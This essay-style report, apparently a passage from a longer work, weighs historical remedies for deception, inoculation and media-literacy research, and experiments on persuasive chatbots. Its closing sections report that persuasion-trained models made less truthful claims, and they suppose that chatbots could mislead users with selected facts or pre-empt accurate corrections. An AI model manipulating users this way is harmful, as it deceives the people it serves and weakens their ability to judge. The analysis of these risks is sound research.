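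Her argument covers only short contact with an untrusted party, not manipulation in general. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than canvassers do, but until now their influence has been limited by the hours one person can spend on another. An AI companion has no such limit, and Barnes suggested that it might come to affect a user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The evolutionary argument may fail even for short contact, because natural selection could build defences only against tactics that our ancestors met.

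The other exception is an assistant that has earned its user's trust. Barnes imagines one that is nearly always right about matters the user can check, such as local news or which product to buy. The user reasonably concludes that it knows more than her friends, and begins to rely on it for answers she cannot check. The vigilance Mercier describes would not protect her, because it includes judging a source by its record. Her trust is well calibrated for questions she can check, but she gets no feedback on the others.

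The company that trains the assistant could get plenty of feedback. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations, and participants could report their beliefs after each one. A persuasive AI could therefore learn under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe, with prompt and clear results from millions of attempts. The people it talks to, however, would seldom find out that it had misled them.

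## What laws, courts and newspapers did

People seldom learn from a deception that nobody reveals to them, so someone else often has to find it and stop it. Premise 3 of the adaptation argument, that people's own judgement protected them more than laws or editors did, understates this need. In several cases from American history where we can check who adapted, publishers, judges and regulators did much of the adapting, and they often took decades.

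### Newspapers that left their parties

In 1870 about nine in ten of the dailies that covered politics in large American cities openly supported a party. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) tracked dailies in 152 cities from then until 1920. The share of papers that called themselves independent rose from 11% to 62%, and their share of circulation rose from 26% to 73%. Excluding papers that described themselves as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic", 40% of papers were independent in 1920.

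A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so the three economists also looked at what newspapers printed. Words beginning with "slander" appeared about one-twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, and about one-thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

The economists then compared the coverage of two scandals, using 17 papers for each. In September 1872 the New York *Sun* published a letter suggesting that a congressman had used shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, to bribe leading Republicans. Eight of the papers supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant. Four of these alluded to the letter but did not report it that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Their articles used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs.

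That language had almost vanished by 1922, when the Teapot Dome scandal began with news that the government had leased naval oil reserves to private companies. But Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury still printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. Fewer readers depended on such papers by then. In 1870, 78% of cities with a daily newspaper had only party papers, but by 1920 only about 15% did.

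Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change mainly by money. Suppose that a paper has a story that would embarrass the politicians it supports. Printing the story would attract C extra readers, each of whom brings in an amount *a* from advertisers and costs an amount *c* in paper and ink. Suppressing it is worth B to the owner, who might receive a bribe or a government printing contract, or simply enjoy helping his side. In a simplified version of their model, the paper prints the story if

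C(a − c) > B

If a story would bring a newspaper 10,000 extra readers worth one cent each, a politician has to offer the paper more than $100 to keep it out. Between 1870 and 1920, honest reporting became worth much more to newspapers. Manufacturers began making newsprint from wood pulp instead of rags, and by 1910 its real price had fallen by about four-fifths. The country's newspaper subscriptions rose from 2.6 million to 33 million over the fifty years. Advertising provided half of newspapers' income in 1880 and 64% in 1910.

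Independent papers gained most in the cities that grew fastest, as the model predicts. Population growth alone could account for about a third of their gain in circulation. The other changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. There were exceptions, such as the *New York Herald*, which had a huge circulation in the 1870s but told its readers very little about Crédit Mobilier.

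Readers helped bring this change about, because the model works only if some of them will buy a paper for its news. They had to prefer the paper with more news, but they didn't need to recognise bias in any particular article. Until 1910, the growth in independent papers came mostly from new papers rather than from party papers becoming independent.

No law required newspapers to leave their parties, so this case fits Westling's phrase about society adapting "on its own" better than his own examples do. The change still took about half a century, and it happened because accurate news was profitable. If readers had mainly wanted to hear that their party was right, a bigger market might not have reduced bias.

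### Patent medicines

Advertising money made newspapers less dependent on political parties, but it left many of them dependent on medicine companies. Patent medicines were branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, usually without revealing the ingredients. They were most popular between the Civil War and 1906. Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound, which promised to cure "female complaints", was nearly one-fifth alcohol. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, for teething babies, contained morphine. Customers who used such products drew the wrong conclusion about them, because the syrup did stop babies from crying.

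In 1880 the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture recommended a national food and drug law. Over the next 25 years members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills, but none became a general law. Medicine companies gave newspapers a reason to oppose such laws by making some advertising contracts void if the state passed a law that hurt the companies' business. In 1905 the magazine *Collier's* exposed these contracts and ran a series called "The Great American Fraud". In it, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams named dangerous and worthless medicines and estimated that Americans spent $75 million a year on such products.

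In June 1906, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which required medicine labels to list the amount of any alcohol, opiates, cocaine or certain other drugs they contained. The historian David Musto cites an estimate that sales of medicines containing such drugs fell by about a third within a few years. So individual judgement did protect some people, but only after the law forced companies to tell them what they were buying.

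The Act did not cover advertisements. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a supposed cancer cure, that the Act also did not forbid false claims on labels about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud people. The Federal Trade Commission, which Congress created in 1914, tried to stop false advertisements as a form of unfair competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had to show harm to competitors, not just to customers.

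Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission clear power over deceptive advertising in March 1938, 32 years after the first law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. A separate law that June required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress passed it after Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in 1937, many of them children. Under the 1906 Act, officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

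### Photographs in court and in the news

Lawyers began using photographs as evidence in American courts in the late 1850s, often to compare signatures. Some judges trusted photographs more than human witnesses. In 1882 the chief justice of Georgia defended the use of a photograph of a murdered man's wound, saying he could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun" (Siegel 2011, *The Similitude of the Wound*).

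Others already doubted photographs. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) describes a dispute in the 1860s over the will of Sylvia Ann Howland, whose estate was worth more than $2 million. Her niece's lawyer called the other side's photographs "hearsay of the sun", because nobody could establish the conditions in which the photographers had taken them. In 1869 New York prosecutors brought a case against William Mumler, who sold portraits in which the sitter's dead relatives seemed to appear. Habgood-Coote quotes the *New York World* asking who could trust a photograph from then on.

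By the 1880s courts were settling on a compromise, accepting a photograph only if someone could testify that it was accurate and answer the other side's questions about it. According to Carter, the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin argues that judges did this by treating photographs like maps and diagrams. The comparison let them admit a new kind of evidence without giving up the principle that evidence comes from witnesses. It also spared jurors from working out for themselves whether a picture was genuine.

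The rule is easy to satisfy. Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence* that the witness can be anyone who knows the subject well enough to say that the picture is accurate, even if someone else took it. Siegel adds that jurors and many judges still treated photographs as proof in themselves, although the law classed them as illustrations.

Sometimes there is no such witness, as with an X-ray of a patient's chest or a cash machine camera's footage of a robbery. For these pictures courts developed what *§ 27.02 Photographs* calls the "silent witness" theory, under which a lawyer has to show that the process that produced the picture is reliable. AI makes this method more important, because a witness who knows someone's voice well can still honestly mistake a clone for it.

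Newspapers took longer than courts to deal with fakes. According to Habgood-Coote, a writer in *Photographic News* reported in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree before printing them. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film-makers passed off footage of toy boats as real battles. By then, reporters had begun to treat invented details as a disgrace, and news photographers gradually adopted the same standard and used "faker" as an insult. But in the 1920s the New York *Evening Graphic* was still illustrating the news with composite pictures, many of them sexualised images of women. Faked news photographs became less common only after the 1930s.

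### Radio hoaxes

After the Martian broadcast of 1938, CBS promised not to use fake news bulletins that way again, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took no further action. The FCC later had a policy against "scare announcements", but dropped it in 1985. In its *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991), the FCC wrote that it had considered the policy "regulatory overkill".

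More hoaxes soon followed. In 1989 a station falsely reported that someone had taken it hostage, and in 1990 another falsely reported a volcanic eruption nearby. A third pretended that the United States was under nuclear attack and played a siren like the one used for real emergencies.

The best-documented hoax began on 13 June 1990 at KROQ, a radio station near Los Angeles. Two presenters invited listeners to confess their crimes on air, and a friend of theirs called in and falsely confessed to murdering his girlfriend. The FCC's *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM, Pasadena California* (1991) found that the presenters had hidden the truth from their managers until April 1991. Meanwhile, the police were investigating the invented murder. After television reported the confession, hundreds of relatives of murder victims got in touch, hoping the confession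 might help solve their own cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocking the Listener's Trust*. The station offered $12,170.98 to cover the sheriff's costs.

In most such cases the FCC could only reprimand a station or take away its licence, so in May 1992 it adopted a rule that let it fine stations up to $25,000. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992) applies only if a station broadcasts a report of a crime or catastrophe that it knows is false, substantial public harm is foreseeable, and that harm happens. All five organisations that submitted formal comments, including CBS and NBC, opposed the rule, arguing that harmful hoaxes were rare and that existing penalties were enough.

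To protect drama, the FCC presumes that a programme with reasonable disclaimers will not cause foreseeable harm. It suggested disclaimers no more than 15 minutes apart as an example of what is reasonable. Welles's play left a much longer gap and would have failed that test.

### How long the remedies took

| Deception | When people recognised the problem | When a remedy came | Who bore the harm in between |
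|---|---|---|---|
| Party bias in newspapers | No clear date; papers openly named their party in 1870 | Gradually, between 1870 and 1920 | Readers in cities with only party papers |
| Hidden drugs in medicines | By 1880 | 1906 | Patients, including babies |
| False medicine advertisements | By 1905 | 1938 | People who bought useless or dangerous cures |
| Misleading photographs in court | 1860s | 1880s to about 1900 | People in lawsuits and criminal trials |
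| Faked news photographs | By 1884 | 1930s | Readers and the people in the pictures |
| Radio hoaxes | 1938, or 1989 for the later series | 1992 | Listeners, police and victims' families |

Some of these dates are debatable. The FCC took 54 years if we count from the Martian broadcast, but less than three from its first reprimand in the later series, in October 1989. The shorter figure shows that a regulator can act fairly quickly when it already exists and controls the licences of those it regulates. Congress took a generation to create the powers needed to stop false medicine advertisements. AI companies now release new models every few months, so even a three-year delay would leave users unprotected through several releases.

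Institutions can also abandon a remedy, as the FCC did. It had to replace its old policy within seven years of dropping it, though we can't know whether that policy would have prevented the hoaxes of 1989 to 1991.

### Whether trust in recordings can survive deepfakes

Habgood-Coote thinks this kind of history gives us reason not to despair about deepfakes. He is answering another philosopher, Regina Rini, who argues that recordings discourage people from lying. A politician who lies about what she said in a speech risks someone playing the tape. Rini thinks the tape can settle the matter because viewers don't have to take anybody's word for it. Once deepfakes are possible, she argues, viewers have to trust whoever supplied the recording, so it becomes little better than another person's testimony.

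Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on other people's standards all along. Deceptive deepfakes violate those standards, as the faked photographs of the 1890s did. If widespread fakery could destroy the value of recordings as evidence, it would have done so long ago. He concludes that deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable. He would strengthen the practice, for example by banning forums where people share deepfakes and making it harder to profit from deepfake pornography.

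Habgood-Coote is probably right that trust in recordings can survive a lot of fakery, but his own examples show how slowly good standards can develop. Newspapers kept printing faked photographs for decades after their trade press had described the practice. Standards can also be bad. Until the 1980s, manufacturers designed colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, so dark-skinned people's faces were often lost in shadow even when photographers did everything correctly. Habgood-Coote describes this problem himself, and calls the history of recordings "a mixed bag".

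Professional standards also work best on people with something to lose. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but it can't punish an anonymous person who posts a deepfake. Habgood-Coote points out that ordinary users can enforce standards too, as when two women started a hashtag in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. That worked against fakes that other users could recognise. He was also reassured by how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake, citing crude videos of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents from 2022. That part of his argument is weaker now that convincing deepfakes are easier to make.

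### Deceptions without a remedy

The table includes only problems that someone eventually tackled, so it probably makes institutions look more effective than they are. A doctor would make the same mistake if she estimated how long an illness lasts by asking only patients who had recovered, because she would leave out those who were still ill or had died of it.

Several problems remain unsolved. Gentzkow and colleagues note that many governments still use their power to influence the press, so cheap printing and large markets have not produced independent newspapers everywhere. In the United States, a 1994 law lets companies sell dietary supplements without first proving that they work. Advertisers have to label native advertisements, yet most readers still fail to recognise them as advertising.

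The record may also have some bias in the other direction. When an editor catches a fake before publication, historians have nothing to write about, so the record may omit quick remedies as well as those that never came. But it also omits the most successful deceptions, because nobody recognised them as a problem. For example, if the KROQ presenters had kept their secret, the police would still have an unsolved murder on file.

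## Teaching people to resist: inoculation and media literacy

When no editor or regulator stops a deception, people have to resist it themselves, and psychologists have tried to teach them how. If the teaching is good, the argument that people will adapt could still be partly right. Even if people learn too little from experience, schools, social media platforms and AI companies might teach them the rest.

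Researchers have mostly tested two methods. Media-literacy training gives people general advice on judging what they read, such as checking where it comes from. Inoculation, or prebunking, exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument or technique so that they resist it later. Both methods usually lead people to believe fewer false items. Researchers disagree about whether people also get better at telling true from false or just believe less of everything.

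### How well people judge news without training

People are already fairly good at judging news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and news that fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, people rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations (SD), a large difference. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 SD, so they leaned towards disbelief.

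People do much worse with edited photographs and deepfakes than with news stories, perhaps because a reader can compare a story's claims with what she already knows, while a good fake face looks like any other face. The news tests may also be easier than judging news in real life, because researchers often take their false items from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick out conspicuous falsehoods, and their true items from established news outlets.

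These participants already rejected too many true stories, so training that only made them more suspicious would not have helped them much. Such training would do more harm outside the laboratory, where false news usually makes up a much smaller share of what people read.

### McGuire's experiments

The American psychologist William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiments on inoculation in 1961. They tested students on what McGuire called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people have hardly ever heard anyone dispute them. Two examples were that everyone should have a chest X-ray once a year to check for tuberculosis and that people should brush their teeth after every meal if they can. McGuire compared a person with such a belief to someone who has grown up in a germ-free environment and is healthy but has no defences.

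His method had three steps:

1. The student learns that there are arguments against the belief. This is a threat, and gives her a reason to defend something she had taken for granted.
2. She meets one of these arguments in a weakened form, such as a sentence or two saying that too much brushing damages the teeth.
3. She reads or writes a refutation of it.

In a later session, students read a full-length essay attacking the belief. On a 15-point scale, average agreement with the truisms was about 12.6 without an attack, and it fell to 6.6 when students read the attack without any preparation. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped, and agreement still fell to 7.4. It fell only to 10.3 among students who had read weakened counter-arguments with refutations. In a companion experiment, this preparation also gave some protection against arguments that students had not seen refuted,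 which suggests that the threat to the belief had led them to think of their own defences.

Later researchers usually make the threat explicit. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which participants read that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then read facts and arguments against the misinformation before seeing it in full.

McGuire was trying to make people hold on to a belief, and his method works the same way whether the belief is true or false. Doctors later stopped recommending yearly chest X-rays for healthy people. The new advice was right, but a student McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been harder to persuade of it.

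### From single arguments to techniques

A teacher can inoculate people against an argument only by knowing it in advance. That is possible for long-running disputes such as climate change, but not for the thousands of rumours that appear online each week. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, therefore began teaching people to recognise techniques that many misleading messages share.

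Their best-known tool is Bad News, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques: impersonating people, writing emotionally, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The jokes and obviously invented stories serve as the weakened dose. People have played the game more than a million times. The British government and the World Health Organization supported Go Viral!, a five-minute version about COVID-19.

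The Cambridge group also made short animated videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five of them on about 5,400 Americans. Each video lasted a minute and a half and explained one technique, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones. A control group watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. Some used the technique, while others were neutral but similar in content and length.

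The videos were best at teaching people to recognise the technique. They widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts by 0.28 to 0.68 SD when participants rated whether a post used the technique. The gap widened by only 0.10 to 0.32 SD when they rated how trustworthy the posts were, and by 0.10 to 0.22 SD when they rated their willingness to share them. The researchers did not ask whether participants believed what the posts said, and some of the manipulative posts made no false claim.

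#### The YouTube test

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers one headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. About 11,400 of them answered, as did about 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video.

Viewers of the videos were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly. At five cents a view, the campaign cost about a dollar for each additional person who could name a technique the next day. The effect was just below the minimum that the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. The video on false dichotomies worked better than the one on emotional language.

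YouTube allowed only one question per person, and every headline in the test used one of the techniques. One read, "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." A viewer who had just learned the term "false dichotomy" and now saw false dichotomies everywhere would have answered correctly. The test could not show whether she would have given the same answer for a headline that used none of the techniques. It is good evidence that an advertisement can teach a term to a few per cent of its audience, but weak evidence that the advertisement protects them, because the test did not measure whether people believed or shared less misinformation.

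### Media-literacy tips

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) ran one of the largest trials of media-literacy training. They tested tips that Facebook had given its users for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of headlines and looking closely at web addresses. In a sample of 4,907 Americans, the tips reduced the share who rated a false headline as accurate from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream news also fell, but by less, so the average difference between ratings of mainstream and false headlines grew by 26.5%. Some of this gain remained several weeks later.

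The researchers repeated the experiment in India. Among 3,273 mostly well-educated people who took part online, the difference grew by 17.5%, but the gain disappeared within weeks. Among 3,744 people interviewed face to face in a largely rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect. Few people there used social media, so advice about it may have meant little to them.

Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) were more worried that people would stop believing true news. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, they tested media-literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. Even people who never take a course receive a kind of training from such news coverage, because they keep reading that fakes are everywhere.

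### The dispute about inoculation

Most early studies of the games reported how much less people believed false news after playing. Some also collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used the original data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral! to measure separately how well people told true news from false and how suspicious they were of news in general.

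Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that people who played inoculation games became better at telling true news from false by 0.17 SD, but control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, also improved by 0.09 SD. The 0.08 SD difference could easily be chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 SD among players and 0.16 SD in the control groups, and that difference was probably not chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more inclined to call news false, and may even do harm by increasing distrust of accurate news.

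They also explained why earlier researchers could have mistaken suspicion for discernment. Suppose that a reader with good discernment (a d′ of 2) believes 93% of true items and 31% of false ones. If she becomes more suspicious but no more discerning, she might believe 84% of the true items and 16% of the false ones. Her belief in false news has fallen by 15 percentage points and her belief in true news by only 9, so the training seems to have worked, even though her d′ is still 2. Her belief in true items fell less because most of them were believable enough to meet even her stricter standard. This problem affects any study that measures discernment by subtracting one average rating from another, including the trials of the videos and the Facebook tips.

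The reanalysis is less conclusive than its title. It compared only eight groups of players with five control groups, and its figures imply that the gain in discernment, allowing for the margin of error, was between about −0.22 and 0.38 standard deviations. The games might therefore have made people somewhat more discerning without the analysis detecting it.

Independent tests of Bad News had similar results, however. In Graham and colleagues' *Mixed News About the Bad News Game*, four teams of psychology students in Canada repeated one of the original experiments with more true posts. All four found that players believed fewer false posts but also fewer true ones, to about the same extent.

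Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They also used signal detection theory, and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall. They concluded that governments and platforms could use inoculation widely without undermining trust in credible news.

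A third group reached the opposite conclusion. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual answers from 30,530 people in 30 experiments. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare several kinds of training even if no experiment tested them side by side. Inoculation barely changed d′ (by 0.002) but raised c by 0.10, so people became more suspicious. Media-literacy training raised c by about the same amount. It also raised d′ by 0.08, but the margin of error just included zero, so Sun and colleagues counted this as no improvement.

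Other reviews do not settle whether inoculation improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 SD, but it measured discernment by subtracting ratings of false items from ratings of true ones. Lu, Hu and colleagues corrected their analysis in 2025, the same year the journal published *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In the corrected analysis, inoculated people found real information more credible, which is hard to explain by suspicion alone. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people, more than any of the other reviews, but it reports only how they responded to misleading content, so it cannot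 distinguish discernment from suspicion.

| Analysis | Evidence on inoculation | Discernment | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No clear gain over control groups | Rose |
| Graham and colleagues | Four repeats of an experiment on one game | No gain | Rose |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 studies, 12 of which measured discernment | Rose by 0.20 SD | Not measured separately, but belief in real information rose |
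| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | Rose | No change |
| Sun and colleagues | 729 inoculated people in the main analysis | No gain | Rose |

### Why the analyses disagree

#### Few inoculated people in the network analysis

The network meta-analysis is large, but little of it concerns inoculation. According to Sun and colleagues' supplement, the main comparison included 19,260 people, of whom 729 received inoculation and more than 5,000 received media-literacy training.

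The way Sun and colleagues prepared the data probably affected the result for inoculation more than the others. To calculate d′, they had to turn ratings into verdicts of true or false, but a four on a seven-point scale is neither. They treated such ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing answers, which removed about 28% of participants. People who choose the midpoint are often unsure, and training might help them most. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only experiments whose scales had no midpoint, no inoculation studies remained.

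#### The choice of news items

Results can also depend on which news items researchers ask people to judge. In the largest study of Bad News, 13,564 players rated three false items and two true ones, and their discernment rose slightly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the two true items were obviously true while the false ones were ambiguous. A player who became more suspicious would doubt the ambiguous items first, and so would seem more discerning. With so few items, a single unusual one can also determine the result. In an experiment by Maertens (2020), 58 people's average reliability rating for real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7 after they played Bad News. Maertens warned that there were too few real items for a reliable measure, and suggested that the fall may have come from using these particular items in a test taken both before and after the game. In a related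 study, ratings of real news had risen.

Several of the early experiments also used far more false news than true. Participants may have noticed this and sensibly become warier by the second test, which would not be an effect of the game. But this can't explain the increase in suspicion after Go Viral!, because those experiments used equal numbers of true and false items.

The findings may conflict mainly because reliable news also uses the techniques that inoculation teaches people to spot. In the video experiments, manipulative posts used the technique and their neutral counterparts did not, so anyone who learned to spot it could tell them apart. But reputable newspapers also print emotional headlines and describe politics as a fight between two camps, so a reader who has learned to distrust these things will wrongly reject some accurate stories. Inoculation may therefore improve people's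 judgement when only misleading items use the technique, and mostly make them suspicious when reliable items use it too. Nobody has yet shown this by giving the same trained people both kinds of test.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found some evidence of a small, specific benefit from an inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy. It made participants 0.11 SD better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but no better at judging true statements or false statements that supported action.

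#### Who did the research

Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two of the best-known advocates of inoculation, co-wrote the analysis by Simchon and colleagues. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises its open data and preregistration (the researchers published their plan before doing the analysis). His main doubt is that all 33 experiments came from their own extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as misinformation that is unrealistically easy to recognise after training, adding more of them does not remove it. Still, Stafford says the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

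The critics had no product to defend, but they did not preregister their reanalysis, and they were arguing for wider use of a statistical method. Stafford also counts the experiments by Hoes and colleagues as an independent test of inoculation, although those experiments tested tips, fact-checks and news coverage instead. The student replications in Canada are better independent evidence, but they cover only one game.

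Pfänder and Altay have been working on another analysis, covering many kinds of training and warning labels. When they presented their progress in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they had data from 13 experiments and said it was "not (yet) clear" whether these methods make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

For now, there is better evidence that videos make people slightly more discerning than that games do. Some researchers have improved the games by adding exercises in which players judge items and find out whether they were right. These players became more discerning, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point about the need for feedback, and suggests that the original games lacked it.

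### Paying people to be accurate

The method that did best in the network meta-analysis was paying participants for correct answers, which involves no teaching. Their d′ was about 0.20 higher than that of participants who were not paid this way, with no change in suspicion. A reader who starts with a d′ of 1.06 and no bias either way would judge about three or four more items correctly in every hundred.

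In 2023 Steve Rathje and colleagues published experiments in which Americans could earn up to a dollar for judging headlines correctly. The payment improved their accuracy mainly by making them more willing to accept true news that favoured the other party. They must already have had much of the knowledge they needed, but without the payment they did not use it. Some of what looks like poor discernment is therefore a lack of effort, or a reluctance to admit that the other side is right.

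This is encouraging in one way, because motivation may be easier to change than skill. But researchers could pay for correct answers only because they already knew which headlines were true, and ordinary readers seldom gain or lose anything by being right about politics. A company can easily pay the people who oversee its AI to be accurate, but it may not know which of their judgements are correct.

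### How long the training lasts

Most researchers test people immediately after training, as they did in 35 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues reviewed. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

In the first experiment, participants estimated what share of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who then read only a misleading petition lowered their estimate from 84% to 80%. Those who read an inoculating message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the message evidently taught them about the scientific consensus as well as protecting their existing beliefs. The inoculated group's advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations on the first day, 0.38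 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

The effect of the game Bad News faded faster. Right after playing, players rated misinformation as less reliable than the control group did, by 0.78 SD. After nine days the difference was 0.24 SD and could have been due to chance. Participants rated only misleading items, so some of what faded may have been general suspicion rather than skill at spotting misinformation. The effects of the videos lasted longer and could persist for a month.

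Maertens and colleagues also gave some participants a booster about ten days after the first session. At 29 days, people who had read the climate message twice had an advantage of 0.48 SD over the control group, compared with 0.28 SD for those who had read it once, though the difference between one and two readings might be due to chance. For Bad News, a second game did not make the effect last a month.

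The boosters for the climate message improved people's memory of it but not their motivation to resist misinformation, and memory better predicted who would still resist. Inoculation therefore seems to work more like teaching than like a vaccine, because it depends on people remembering what they learned, and they forget it unless they review it. A platform could repeat a video at five cents a view, but it would have to keep doing so, and it would need new lessons whenever misinformation techniques changed.

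### A persuader that answers back

McGuire's students had to resist an essay, and nearly all later experiments have also used fixed messages, such as a petition, a headline or a post. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation and found that inoculated people resisted such messages about 0.43 standard deviations better than people who had not been inoculated. That is a respectable effect, larger than most effects found for telling true news from false.

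Unlike an essay, a chatbot can ask a reader why she disagrees, respond to that reason, and try a different argument if the first one fails. An inoculated person starts such a conversation with one or two refutations that someone else prepared, and she may run out of them quickly. McGuire and Papageorgis found that inoculation also gave protection against new arguments, which offers some hope that she would think of more refutations herself. But their students had to resist only a single essay, rather than an opponent who could answer each new defence.

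A further weakness of training people to spot manipulation techniques is that it helps only if the persuader uses them. A chatbot that politely offered accurate facts would use none of the techniques taught in the Cambridge videos, even if it had chosen the facts to mislead. Developers already have a reason to make chatbots polite, since users generally prefer polite answers. Someone who has learned to associate manipulation with anger and incoherence might even trust a calm falsehood more, although the experiments have not tested this.

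People who spot manipulation may still give in to it, like a customer who sees through a sales assistant's flattery but buys the jacket anyway. Across many experiments, training has improved people's detection of misinformation more reliably than it has protected their attitudes against it. The video experiments, too, had much smaller effects on trust and sharing than on recognising a manipulation technique.

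Persuaders can also use inoculation. A chatbot could warn a user that journalists will try to turn her against a product or a candidate, give her a weak version of their argument, and rebut it. If McGuire's method worked as well here as it did for beliefs about toothbrushing, an accurate correction would be less likely to change her mind.

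## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in ordinary use

When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, participants' views typically move by about ten points on a 100-point scale. But when a chatbot slipped political arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, users' views hardly changed. Both results can be right, because a persuader needs both power, the ability to change someone's mind during a conversation, and reach, the ability to get into a conversation about the subject. We can judge how much resistance people would have to learn only from a persuader's power, because a persuader without reach fails whether or not its audience has learned anything.

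### What makes a chatbot persuasive

One of the largest studies of persuasive chatbots, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025. More than 42,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) puts the average shift in opinion at about ten points out of 100. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message.

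Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training mattered more. The researchers trained some models further on persuasive conversations and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. Such methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), these methods could make a very small, freely available model as persuasive as the biggest commercial ones. A campaign or government therefore wouldn't need a leading AI company's permission to build a persuasive chatbot.

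The AI's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The best of eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved people 2.3 points further than a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographic group added little, although many people have feared tailored persuasion since 2018, when they learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters.

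The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The researchers checked more than 466,000 factual claims. Perhaps a model runs out of true claims when it has to produce dozens for one side.

Telling a model to give more facts does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction with Americans. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13.

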